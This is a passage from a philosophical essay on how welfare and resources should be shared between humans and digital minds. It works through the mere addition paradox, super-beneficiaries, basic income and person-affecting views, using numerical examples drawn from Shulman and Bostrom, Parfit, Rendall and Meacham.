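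Digital minds might escape diminishing returns. Boredom and tolerance reduce the pleasure humans get from repeating an experience, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designers could weaken these effects in digital minds. A digital mind could also buy faster hardware and live more subjective years, with nearly constant returns until its speed approached the limits of the technology. The Arb Research commentary doubts that a mind that never tired of a pleasure could function, since it might repeat that pleasure forever. Such a mind could still have a very good life according to hedonism, but not according to a theory on which a good life needs a balance of different goods.

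Diminishing returns also allow the premise to apply in more cases. It applies when, over the whole change, humans release more resources per unit of welfare lost than digital minds use per unit gained. If welfare is proportional to the square root of resources for both groups, moving from welfare levels of 80 for humans and 10 for digital minds to equal welfare raises the total even if a digital mind needs up to about 3.6 times as many resources as a human at the same level.

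Losses in transfer, by contrast, reduce the welfare that equalizing can produce. Administration uses up some resources, and people may produce less if they can't keep what they produce. If a unit of welfare always takes 10 units of resources for a human and 1 for a digital mind, equalizing raises total welfare as long as more than a tenth of the resources humans give up reaches the digital minds. In outcome B, lowering every human from 80 to 20 frees 6,000 billion units of resources, but raising every digital mind from 10 to 20 takes only 900 billion. Equalizing would therefore lead to B if 85 per cent of the freed resources were lost, and B is still better than A+ under the premise.

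### Which kind of equality

Philosophers argued about whether to equalize welfare or resources long before anyone applied the question to digital minds. In *What is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) imagines a parent writing a will for several children, including one who is blind, a playboy with expensive tastes and a poet with humble needs. A parent who wants them to have equal welfare will leave them unequal shares. Dworkin preferred equality of resources, partly because equalizing welfare seems to reward expensive tastes.

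Arneson (1989) describes a problem with giving people equal resources. Smith and Jones have similar tastes and abilities, but Smith has a severe physical disability and needs expensive crutches. If both receive the same amount, Smith must spend most of it on crutches, and it seems forced to say that their conditions are equal. One reply, which Arneson attributes to Dworkin, is to count healthy or damaged legs among a person's resources.

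Humans who share a world with digital minds that are cheap to run look more like Smith than like the playboy, because they didn't choose to need food, warmth and medical care. This might change if any human could cheaply become an emulation, since someone who insisted on keeping a biological body could then seem to have an expensive taste. But giving up one's body is a much greater sacrifice than giving up champagne, and many people doubt they would survive the change.

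Sen uses a similar case against utilitarianism. A disabled person gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does, so a utilitarian gives the wizard more income. The disabled person is then worse off both because they have less income and because they get less utility from a given income. If utility rises with the square root of income, a utilitarian would give the wizard four-fifths of the money, whereas equalizing welfare would require giving four-fifths to the disabled person.

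Sen had earlier proposed a Weak Equity Axiom to rule out the utilitarian result. As Matsuyama states it in *Equality of Capabilities and the Weak Equity Axiom*, if one person would be worse off than another whenever their incomes were equal, that person must receive at least as much income as the other. In the model with costs of 10 and 1, humans are the group that would be worse off with equal resources. Equalizing welfare or resources satisfies the axiom, but maximizing total welfare violates it. By 1979, Sen thought the axiom demanded more than he needed, because giving some weight to disadvantage as well as to the size of the benefit is enough to depart from utilitarianism.

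Sen also objects to equal welfare. Suppose the disabled person has no less utility than others because he is cheerful by temperament or expects little from life. Equal welfare then gives him no extra help, although he still can't move around as others can. Designers could make cheerful digital minds on purpose. Shulman and Bostrom mention minds whose only preference is that a certain red button be pressed at least once. On some preference theories, such a mind could have high welfare while owning nothing, and equal welfare would direct resources to humans. Someone who shares Sen's worry will think equal welfare overlooks what the digital minds lack.

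### Super-beneficiaries and the utility monster

Sen's pleasure-wizard is a milder version of the utility monster, which Robert Nozick described in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains far more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it, so utilitarianism seems to require everyone to be sacrificed to it. *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* (Ghatanathoah, 2012) describes the monster as a creature whose returns from resources do not diminish, which removes the usual utilitarian reason for sharing them.

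Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiaries" for minds that turn resources into welfare very efficiently, because they consider the name "utility monster" potentially offensive. They distinguish super-beneficiaries from super-patients, whose interests count for more because they have a higher moral status. A digital mind might become a super-beneficiary by running faster, feeling pleasure more often or more intensely, having preferences that are easy to satisfy, or achieving more knowledge and friendship than any human could. Larger or smaller minds might also be more efficient than human-sized ones, since it would be a coincidence if human brains were the best size.

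Caviola and Saad use the same term for minds whose individual capacity for welfare vastly exceeds a human's, which is different from efficiency. A mind with a thousand times a human's capacity would not be especially efficient if it cost ten thousand times as much to run. Participants in their survey who doubted that such minds would appear soon thought there would be little commercial reason to build them and that doing so would be difficult.

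Shulman and Bostrom also list rapid reproduction as a way for digital minds to become super-beneficiaries. The Arb Research commentary objects that a large population may produce most of the world's welfare even if none of its members is efficient and the population as a whole is no more efficient. The distinction matters for equalizing welfare because adding worse-off digital minds lowers the common level, while greater efficiency raises it.

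Now suppose that resources start out equally divided, so that digital minds are better off, with welfare of 89 each compared with 8.9 for each human. Moving to equal welfare would raise each human by 38 units and lower each digital mind by 42. Total welfare would fall from 8,099 billion to 4,684 billion, because resources would go to humans, who gain less welfare from them. The equalizing premise does not determine whether this change is an improvement. Telic egalitarians have a reason to favour it, while total utilitarians would rather give the humans' remaining resources to the digital minds.

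Giving some priority to the worse off may not protect humans much here. When a unit of welfare takes 10 units of resources for humans and 1 for digital minds, a planner who maximizes the sum of the square roots of welfare would put humans at about 1 and digital minds at about 98. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms would divide resources equally, as at the start of this example, and leximin would equalize welfare.

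Equalizing and the utility monster are therefore different threats to humans. Equalizing lowers human welfare only when digital minds are worse off, and lowers it greatly only when there are many of them or when raising their welfare takes a lot of resources. If there were 10 billion humans and one badly off digital mind, raising it to their level could take almost nothing from anyone. A single utility monster would have a claim on everything humans own, even if it were already far happier than they are. Someone can accept the equalizing premise and reject Nozick's monster, because the premise never implies that an unequal outcome is better than another outcome.

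One threat can still follow the other, because total utilitarians would not stop at equal welfare, just as they would not stop at B. Shulman and Bostrom point out that many other views also face a version of Nozick's problem. Even if nobody violates anyone's rights, super-beneficiaries may have stronger claims than humans to public money and natural resources, which would leave less that humans could justifiably claim.

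### Sharing a basic income

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which many people have proposed as a response to unemployment caused by AI. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to the payment as humans do and multiply quickly, the money soon runs out. Equal payments would then fall below what a human needs to live, towards what a digital mind needs. Alternatively, they consider rationing the income by how much each recipient would benefit, counting equal benefits equally. Most of it would then go to digital minds, because the money that buys a human one more day of life could buy a digital mind a year.

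In the resource model, equal payments correspond to equal resources, and rationing by benefit corresponds to the highest total. The example omits equal welfare. The Arb Research commentary similarly objects that Shulman and Bostrom assume equality of resources takes precedence over equality of welfare. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates unfairly against those who don't receive them. If humans need more to live than digital minds do, a government could pay humans more for the same reason.

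This seems right as an objection to equal payments, but it does not show that the money would last. Suppose that a human needs 100 units to survive, a digital mind needs 10, and the government has 8,900 billion units to distribute among 10 billion humans and the digital minds. Equal payments would be enough for the humans only if there were at most 79 billion digital minds. Payments in proportion to need would keep everyone alive until there were 790 billion. If the number of digital minds doubled every year, it would grow from 79 billion to 790 billion in a little over three years.

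In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that a universal safety net would require limits on reproduction in the short run, not only in the very long run. Their earlier paper imagines people making a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Human societies would surely restrict this, perhaps by issuing permits or by making parents first deposit enough money to support the child. If those restrictions would be fair for humans, similar ones may be fair for digital minds. Such restrictions would determine how many minds exist, which the equalizing premise takes as given.

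Bostrom and Shulman note that two beings with the same moral status may deserve different treatment if their interests differ. Their example is giving a life-saving treatment to a younger person rather than an older one because the younger person will benefit more. By that reasoning, a digital mind that could live for a year on what keeps a human alive for a day may have the stronger claim to those resources. Equal status alone does not settle whether an extra unit of resources should go to the being who needs more to reach a decent life or to the one who would gain more from that unit.

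### A small share for humans

In A+, humans could not live on the 0.01 per cent of resources that Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would leave them, because each would have less than a tenth of a unit and almost no welfare. The compromise works only if digital minds make the world vastly richer.

If a unit of welfare again takes 10 units of resources for a human and 1 for a digital mind, keeping 10 billion humans at 80 on 0.01 per cent of all resources would require about 9,000 times the resources in A+. If the other 99.99 per cent went to 90 billion digital minds, each would be at almost 889,000. Equal welfare would put everyone at about 421,000, if a human life could be that good, but it would cut total welfare nearly in half. The compromise keeps humans as well off as they were in A+, but it is extremely unequal, and an egalitarian would have reason to transfer more to humans. If no human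 life could be better than 100, equality would be possible only by bringing the digital minds down to 100 or below.

The Arb Research commentary criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for not explaining why this small share might be over 90 per cent as desirable for humans as having everything. It assumes they are relying on diminishing returns, since someone with a very high standard of living may gain little from more resources.

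If desirability is measured by human welfare, returns to resources would have to diminish very quickly for the claim to hold. With square-root returns, 0.01 per cent of the resources gives humans only 1 per cent of the welfare they could have had. With logarithmic returns, reaching 90 per cent would take total resources of at least 10<sup>40</sup> times the amount at which human lives have zero welfare. The claim is much easier to accept if human welfare has a ceiling, because a small share of a rich enough world could then bring people close to it. The commentary notes Bostrom's earlier suggestion, in *Astronomical Waste*, that advanced technology might offer humans very good lives that use a great many resources. If so, a ceiling might lie far above anything people can now imagine, and reaching it could take a larger share.

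Bostrom and Shulman later considered three other minimums, and they think the case for them is plausible but weakens from the first to the third. The first is that everybody should have at least a fantastically good life. The second is that everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, provided no extraterrestrials have a claim to them. The third is that humanity as it now exists should control a significant fraction of all resources, for example 10 per cent. For 10 billion people, the second minimum adds up to 0.001 per cent of the total, compared with 0.01 per cent in the original compromise. Since none of these minimums depends on how well off digital minds are, humans could receive all three and still be the worst-off beings in the population.

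## Better outcomes, individual complaints and the option of not creating

Even if B is better than A+, it may not follow that humans must bring B about. Someone could accept the ranking and still think no human has to give up 60 units of welfare, or that nobody may take them by force. The comparison also leaves out the option of never creating the digital minds, which humans would find easiest to live with. Under that option, A, every human stays at 80 and there is no worse-off group to raise.

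### Comparing complaints one at a time

Some moral views resolve conflicts by comparing individuals' complaints, without adding up benefits across individuals. A human can complain that B is 60 units worse for them than A+, and a digital mind can complain that A+ is 10 units worse for it than B. If the strongest single complaint decides the matter, and its strength is the size of the loss, A+ wins whether there are nine digital minds per human or nine million.

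Giving priority to the worse off need not change this. With square-root weighting, the human's loss is 4.47 and the digital mind's gain is 1.31. With logarithms, the loss is still twice the gain. Only a much steeper weighting makes the gain larger than the loss. With the negative reciprocal, for example, the digital mind's gain is 0.05 and the human's loss is 0.0375.

One could instead measure a complaint by how badly off the person making it would be. The digital minds then have the stronger complaint, since each would be at 10 in A+ and nobody would be below 20 in B. But, like leximin, this measure would favour levelling no matter how little each digital mind gained.

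Comparing losses also gives different answers depending on how we divide up the change. In each of the four smaller moves from A+ to B described earlier, the largest individual loss is smaller than the gain to each digital mind that moves. If we judge changes by the largest individual loss, we will therefore favour each of these moves but oppose going from A+ to B directly. The resulting ranking of outcomes is not transitive. This may matter less to people who use complaints only to decide what we may do to one another, but humans who agreed to each move on these grounds would still end up at 20.

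### Whether small gains add up

The best-known dispute about adding up benefits concerns rescues in which everyone has the same amount to lose. Suppose you can save either Al or both Bob and Cait. Parfit thought you should save the two, and wrote: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." The philosopher John Taurek thought you may save either Al or the other two. Each claimed that his view treats people as equals.

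Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, argues that equality supports neither side. He compares Parfit's principle to majority rule and Taurek's to unanimity rule, under which one option beats another only if every voter prefers it. Both rules are anonymous, meaning that swapping the names of two voters never changes the result. One more vote can break a tie under majority rule but not under unanimity rule, and Muñoz sees no clear link between this difference and equality. Supermajority rules also don't let one more vote break a tie, yet they seem to treat voters equally.

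In a vote between A+ and B, 90 billion digital minds would outvote 10 billion humans. If the vote had to be unanimous, neither outcome would win, because each group would have a veto. Humans could therefore demand a veto without claiming to matter more than digital minds, but the veto would not make A+ better than B. If B already existed, the digital minds could use the same veto to keep it. Majority rule doesn't measure how much each voter stands to gain or lose.

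The running case is harder than the rescue case because its stakes are unequal. As Muñoz notes, Parfit did not think that you have to cure two people's headaches rather than save one person's life. So a person can think that the numbers matter when stakes are equal and still deny that small gains outweigh a large loss.

A gain of 10 may not be small in the relevant sense, though, since it doubles a digital mind's welfare and is a sixth of what each human loses. If there were 99 digital minds to each human, putting everyone at 10.8 would also make total welfare higher than in A+, but each human would lose 69.2 units so that each digital mind could gain 0.8. An intermediate view could let gains add up only if each is at least, say, a tenth of the loss on the other side. It would accept B in the running case and reject the outcome at 10.8, which is roughly where many people begin to doubt the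 equalizing premise.

This view faces the same problem with small moves. Starting with one human and 99 digital minds, a planner could equalize welfare between the human and one digital mind, then among those two and two more, then among those four and four more, and so on. Seven such moves can bring everyone to 10.8, and in each, every gainer can gain at least as much as any loser loses. The intermediate view allows each of the seven moves but not their combined result. Its defenders can say that we should judge a policy by its whole effect on each person, but they then need to explain why a change that would be fine if the planner stopped there is objectionable as part of a longer series.

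### Where Rendall stops the sequence

Opponents of adding up benefits often appeal to the separateness of persons, the idea that a benefit to one person cannot compensate another for a loss. Rendall uses this idea to defend levelling, although humans might expect it to protect them from levelling. Rendall also uses it to object to an earlier step.

He compares two examples. In the first, everything happens to you. You would choose seventy good years over seventy million years of toil in a sweatshop with heating, padded chairs and a radio. If you were offered seventy million years in a colder, harder sweatshop in addition to your seventy good ones, you should accept, because each extra day is worth living, if only barely. But you should then refuse to trade the seventy good years for improvements to the sweatshop.

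In the second example, the good life belongs to a man called Robinson, and a million other people work in the cold sweatshop. If Robinson joins them, all 1,000,001 can have heating, padded chairs and a radio. Rendall thinks this exchange is an improvement. When you refused the final offer, you had seventy good years to compensate for the cold, whereas the workers have only their lives in the sweatshop.

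So within one life, the step to refuse is the last one, in which the good years are lost. Between lives, Rendall accepts the corresponding step and rejects the addition that led to it. He set this out in a 2012 conference paper, an earlier version of the article discussed in connection with thresholds. He supposes that J is the last world in the series from A to Z in which lives are satisfactory. Before J, he accepts both the additions and the levellings. At J, he holds that K is better than J+ but worse than J, and concludes that J+ is worse than J. On his view, anyone already in J+ should move to K by redistributing, and then try to lower the birth rate so that more of the next generation can have satisfactory lives.

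In the running case, humans should not create the first 90 billion digital minds if a life at 20 is not satisfactory. If a life at 20 is satisfactory but a life at 3 is not, they may create those minds and bring everyone to 20, but should not then add 900 billion more at level 1. Rendall does not object to levelling in either case.

Rendall thinks J+ is worse because its inequality makes it better to move on to K, which is worse than J, and not because inequality is bad in itself. He gives the analogy of a man who means to give a coin to Oxfam but, on a whim, promises his daughter chewing gum. After the promise, the best thing the man can do is buy the gum, which is worse than what he would otherwise have done. If K were impossible, J+ would not have this drawback, and Rendall would see nothing wrong with creating the extra people.

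The analogy works only if somebody acts on the new reason. The father buys the gum, but the people in J+ might never redistribute. The move to K would then never happen, and it is hard to see how the desirability of that move makes J+ worse. Rendall's argument seems better as advice not to choose J+ than as a ranking of outcomes. In the later article, he instead held that J+ is at least as good as J and accepted that "better than" is not transitive here. In both versions, he judged levelling to be an improvement.

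### Rankings that depend on the other options

The three judgements behind the mere addition paradox conflict only if the comparison between two outcomes stays the same when a third becomes possible. Parfit gave an example in which the comparison changes. A woman can have a child with a mild disability or have no child, and neither choice seems wrong. Suppose she could also have the same child without the disability. Having the child with the disability now seems wrong, but having no child is still permissible, because then there is nobody she has failed to benefit.

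Creating digital minds at 10, creating none, and creating them at 20 resemble the woman's three options, except in how much people must sacrifice. Parfit doesn't mention the woman sacrificing anything to avoid the disability, whereas each human loses 60 units of welfare if the digital minds are raised to 20. Perhaps so large a loss excuses leaving them at 10. But we usually expect parents to make sacrifices for their own children that they could decline to make for strangers, and creators of digital minds may be more like parents.

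Boonin-Vail (1996), in *Don't stop thinking about tomorrow*, used this kind of dependence to solve a version of the paradox that is about choices. As Parfit reports the solution, choosing A+ is no worse than choosing A if these are the only options, but it is worse if B is also possible. We can then say that, of the three, A is the best choice and A+ the worst.

Parfit agreed that this is coherent, but he thought it left the original paradox about outcomes unresolved. If B is not a worse outcome than A, we still need a reason why choosing B would be worse. People who reject act consequentialism, the view that we should always do what has the best results, might appeal to a constraint on how we may bring about good outcomes. Parfit could not find one that applied, since there is no constraint against having more than two children.

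In the running case, each living human loses 60 units if B is chosen. A constraint against imposing such losses could explain why humans should not choose B over A. But it would also count against moving from A+ to B, so it is an objection to levelling itself and does not depend on what other options are available.

Temkin's 1987 suggestion, unlike Boonin-Vail's, was about outcomes. The inequality in A+ might count against it only in a comparison with B, as on one of the conditional egalitarian views described earlier. All three judgements can then be true, but only if we give up transitivity. If A+ is no worse than A but not better, someone choosing among all three can still pick A, since neither of the others is better. If A+ is better than A, perhaps because the digital minds' work benefits humans, then every option is worse than one of the others, and the ranking gives no basis for choosing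 among them. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin later argued more cautiously that we must give up either transitivity or some other deeply held principle. Ross (2015), in *Rethinking the Person-Affecting Principle*, replies that even someone who accepts a person-affecting view like Temkin's can keep transitivity.

The philosopher John Broome would keep transitivity by describing the outcomes more fully. In an example of his that Rendall recounts, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering and home to Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it is cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. His preferences no longer form a circle once we distinguish staying at home from staying at home as a coward. We could likewise distinguish A+ when nobody can do better for the digital minds from A+ when somebody could have produced B. Johann Frick's phrase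 "context-dependent betterness", from the title of a chapter on the paradox, suits rankings of this general kind.

The drawback, as with conditional egalitarianism, is that a discovery nobody uses could make A+ worse without changing anyone's life. Parfit rejected this implication for outcomes, and it is inconsistent with any theory that ranks outcomes by welfare alone.

### Minimizing harm

In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham gives a rule for choosing between options rather than a fixed ranking of outcomes. Each individual's peak is the highest welfare level they have in any available outcome, counting non-existence as zero. The harm an outcome does is the total amount by which the individuals who exist in it fall short of their peaks. An option is permissible if no other option does less harm.

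The table applies the rule to the running case, with harm in billions of units.

| Available outcomes | Harm in A | Harm in A+ | Harm in B | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A+ | 0 | 0 | – | A or A+ |
| A+ and B | – | 900 | 600 | B |
| A and B | 0 | – | 600 | A |
| A, A+ and B | 0 | 900 | 600 | A |

A does no harm in any of these choices because the digital minds do not exist in it and so cannot fall short of their peaks. When the same individuals exist in every available outcome, their peaks are the same whichever outcome we assess, so the outcome with the highest total welfare does the least harm. Meacham's rule therefore favours B over A+ for the same reason total utilitarianism does. If U were also possible, with humans at 1 and digital minds at 23, the rule would require U once the digital minds existed.

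The rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because A and A+ are both permissible when they are the only options, but A+ becomes impermissible when B is added. Meacham counts this as a strength. He proves that if every choice includes at least one permissible option, no theory can give the intuitive verdict in all three pairwise choices without violating independence.

Even so, the order in which people consider their options can now matter. Suppose a committee first compares A with B and discards B. It then compares A with A+ and finds both permissible, although it would have rejected A+ if it had considered all three outcomes together. These verdicts violate what *Acyclic Population Ethics and Menu-Dependent Relations* calls Path Independence, but they satisfy Property α, a weaker condition that the paper recommends. Property α requires an option that is permissible in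 a large set to remain permissible when other options are removed. A committee that follows the rule can avoid the problem by considering all its options at once.

Another problem is that the rule makes it very hard to justify creating anyone. If 90 billion digital minds would have wonderful lives and one would have a welfare level of −1, creating them does one unit of harm and not creating them does none, so the rule forbids creating them. The same can happen when every life would be good. Suppose developers could give half of the digital minds a welfare level of 20 and half a level of 10, or give all of them 15. Each option does harm compared with the other, so the rule forbids both and allows only the option of not creating the minds.

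Meacham discusses a similar objection, that treating good and bad lives so differently would oblige humans to stop having children. He replies that our reactions to human extinction also reflect other concerns, such as the value of the species and people's right to have children. He adds that deciding not to have a child may indirectly harm people. The second reply seems weaker when applied to a company that could choose not to create 90 billion minds.

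### Existing people and their replacements

Person-affecting views can protect living humans in a choice between A, A+ and B but permit replacing them in a different choice. The verdicts depend largely on whose welfare each view counts.

Presentism counts only people who are alive at the time of the choice. Necessitarianism counts only those who will exist whatever anyone chooses. A view associated with the economist Partha Dasgupta first discards any outcome that is worse than another with the same individuals or, in a broader version, with the same number of individuals. It then picks whichever remaining outcome is best for those who will exist in any case.

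Weak actualism permits an outcome if no alternative is better for the people who exist in that outcome. A view proposed by the philosopher Teruji Thomas ranks one outcome above another only if it does less harm, in roughly Meacham's sense, and has more total welfare. It permits any outcome that no other outcome ranks above.

The table gives these views' verdicts on three choices. The first is the running case. In the second, the digital minds' work raises every human in A+ to 81. In the third, humans either continue or are replaced. If they continue, 10 billion living humans and 100 billion future ones are all at 80. If they are replaced, someone kills the living humans early, leaving them with lives at 10, and creates 100 billion digital minds at 100 instead of the future humans. Where a view has to compare totals for individuals who don't exist in one of the outcomes, non-existence counts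 as zero.

| View | A, A+ or B | The same, with humans at 81 in A+ | Continue or replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism and necessitarianism | A or A+ | A+ | continue |
| Dasgupta (same individuals) | A | A | continue |
| Dasgupta (same number) | A | A | replace |
| Meacham | A | A | replace |
| Weak actualism | A or B | B | either |
| Thomas | A or B | B | either |

Presentism and necessitarianism protect living humans in all three choices, but only by giving no weight to digital minds that do not yet exist. Both views permit humans to create 90 billion beings with a welfare level of 10 when those beings could have had 20. In the second choice, they require this because it gives each human one extra unit of welfare.

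Dasgupta's view treats the digital minds more fairly. It discards A+ because B is better for the same population, and then ranks A above B for the humans' sake. But if B contained just one more digital mind than A+, neither version of the first step would discard A+, and the view would select A+ in the second step. Letting the first step discard outcomes that are clearly worse, even if the population sizes differ slightly, would fix this but make the rule less exact.

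Under weak actualism and Thomas's view, offering humans a small benefit in the second choice leaves them worse off. Both views permit A when the addition leaves humans at 80. If the addition would instead raise them to 81, A+ is better than A for the humans, so A is no longer permissible. But B rules out A+, so only B is permissible, and each human ends up at 20.

In the third choice, Meacham's verdict depends on how he matches individuals across outcomes. He always matches a living human with the same human. He matches as many future people as possible with one another, even if they would be different individuals. Future humans at welfare level 80 therefore have digital counterparts at 100, so creating those humans does 2,000 billion units of harm, while killing the living humans does only 700 billion.

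Meacham matches individuals in this way to deal with what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a girl of 14 has a child whose life is hard but worth living. If she waited until 21, she would have a different child with a much better life. Having the child now seems wrong, though it isn't worse for either child if we match individuals strictly by identity. The same problem arises if a company launches digital minds now at welfare level 10 instead of waiting a year to launch different ones at level 20.

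Treating the two groups of digital minds as counterparts explains what is wrong with the early launch, but it also supports replacing future humans. If we matched only identical individuals, Meacham's rule would require humans to continue but would permit the early launch. Someone who thinks that humans should continue and that the early launch is wrong could match only minds of the same kind. But the theory considers only how well each individual's life goes, so the reason for that limit would have to come from outside it.

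### After the digital minds exist

Humans usually choose between A, A+ and B in two stages. They first decide whether to create the digital minds and later decide how to share welfare with them. By the second stage, A is no longer possible, even if humans delete the digital minds, because the world would still have contained 90 billion of them, with shorter and presumably worse lives.

Boonin-Vail's solution, Meacham's rule and Dasgupta's view all favour A at the first stage and B at the second. So does Rendall's 2012 argument if a life at 20 is not satisfactory. If such a life is satisfactory, his argument allows humans to create the digital minds and then bring everyone to 20. None of these views helps humans who are already in A+ and want to stay at 80. Temkin's proposal doesn't protect them at the second stage either, because the inequality in A+ counts fully in a comparison with B.

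Presentism has different implications before and after the digital minds are created. Beforehand, only humans count, so A+ is permissible. Afterwards, the digital minds count too, so B is better on a simple sum of everyone's gains and losses. Presentists who create digital minds to gain one unit each must therefore expect their own view to favour B later, which puts them at 20. If they cannot prevent this, they do better to choose A.

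They might try to prevent it by making B impossible, for example by designing the minds so that nobody could improve their lives. If A+ is objectionable only because B is possible, creating the minds after such sabotage seems acceptable. The natural answer is that B was possible when the designers made their decision, so they chose A+ over B and did 900 billion units of harm by Meacham's count. But people who inherited the design and could not change it could choose only between A and A+, so the rule would permit them to create the minds.

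Most humans may never face the first stage. One company or government could create the digital minds without asking anyone, and everybody else would face the issue only once A+ and B were the remaining options. Advice against creating digital minds is of little use to them, whatever claims they have against the creators.

Objections to the levelling step still apply when A is no longer available. Someone who denies that nine gains of 10 can outweigh a loss of 60 can still deny it after the digital minds exist. Perfectionists who fear losing the best things in life and group prioritarians who favour the humans as a group can also still object.

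Humans can also accept that B is better but deny that they must bring it about. In Parfit's example of the stranger's arms, you may decline to make a great sacrifice even though making it would be the better choice. Losing 60 units out of 80 is surely a great sacrifice, so each human may be free to decline it. Those who are willing to make the sacrifice have less freedom in how they use it. It would be wrong to save one arm when the same sacrifice would save both, and similarly wrong to raise only one digital mind to 20 when the same sacrifice could raise nine.

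Even if two humans are each free to keep their resources, that does not settle whether others may take them. The humans might still have to pay a tax, and their freedom to keep the resources does not mean that digital minds are forbidden from moving them. To rule that out, the humans need a right that others not take what is theirs. Such a right can hold even when taking would produce a better outcome, just as it could be wrong to kill one person to spare a vast number of people a headache, even if the outcome would be better. A right to property is easier to override than a right not to be killed, and it protects only what people have a just claim to own. If the humans' advantage comes from the digital minds' unpaid work, the digital minds may have a claim to part of it, and returning that part would not take anything that belongs to the humans.
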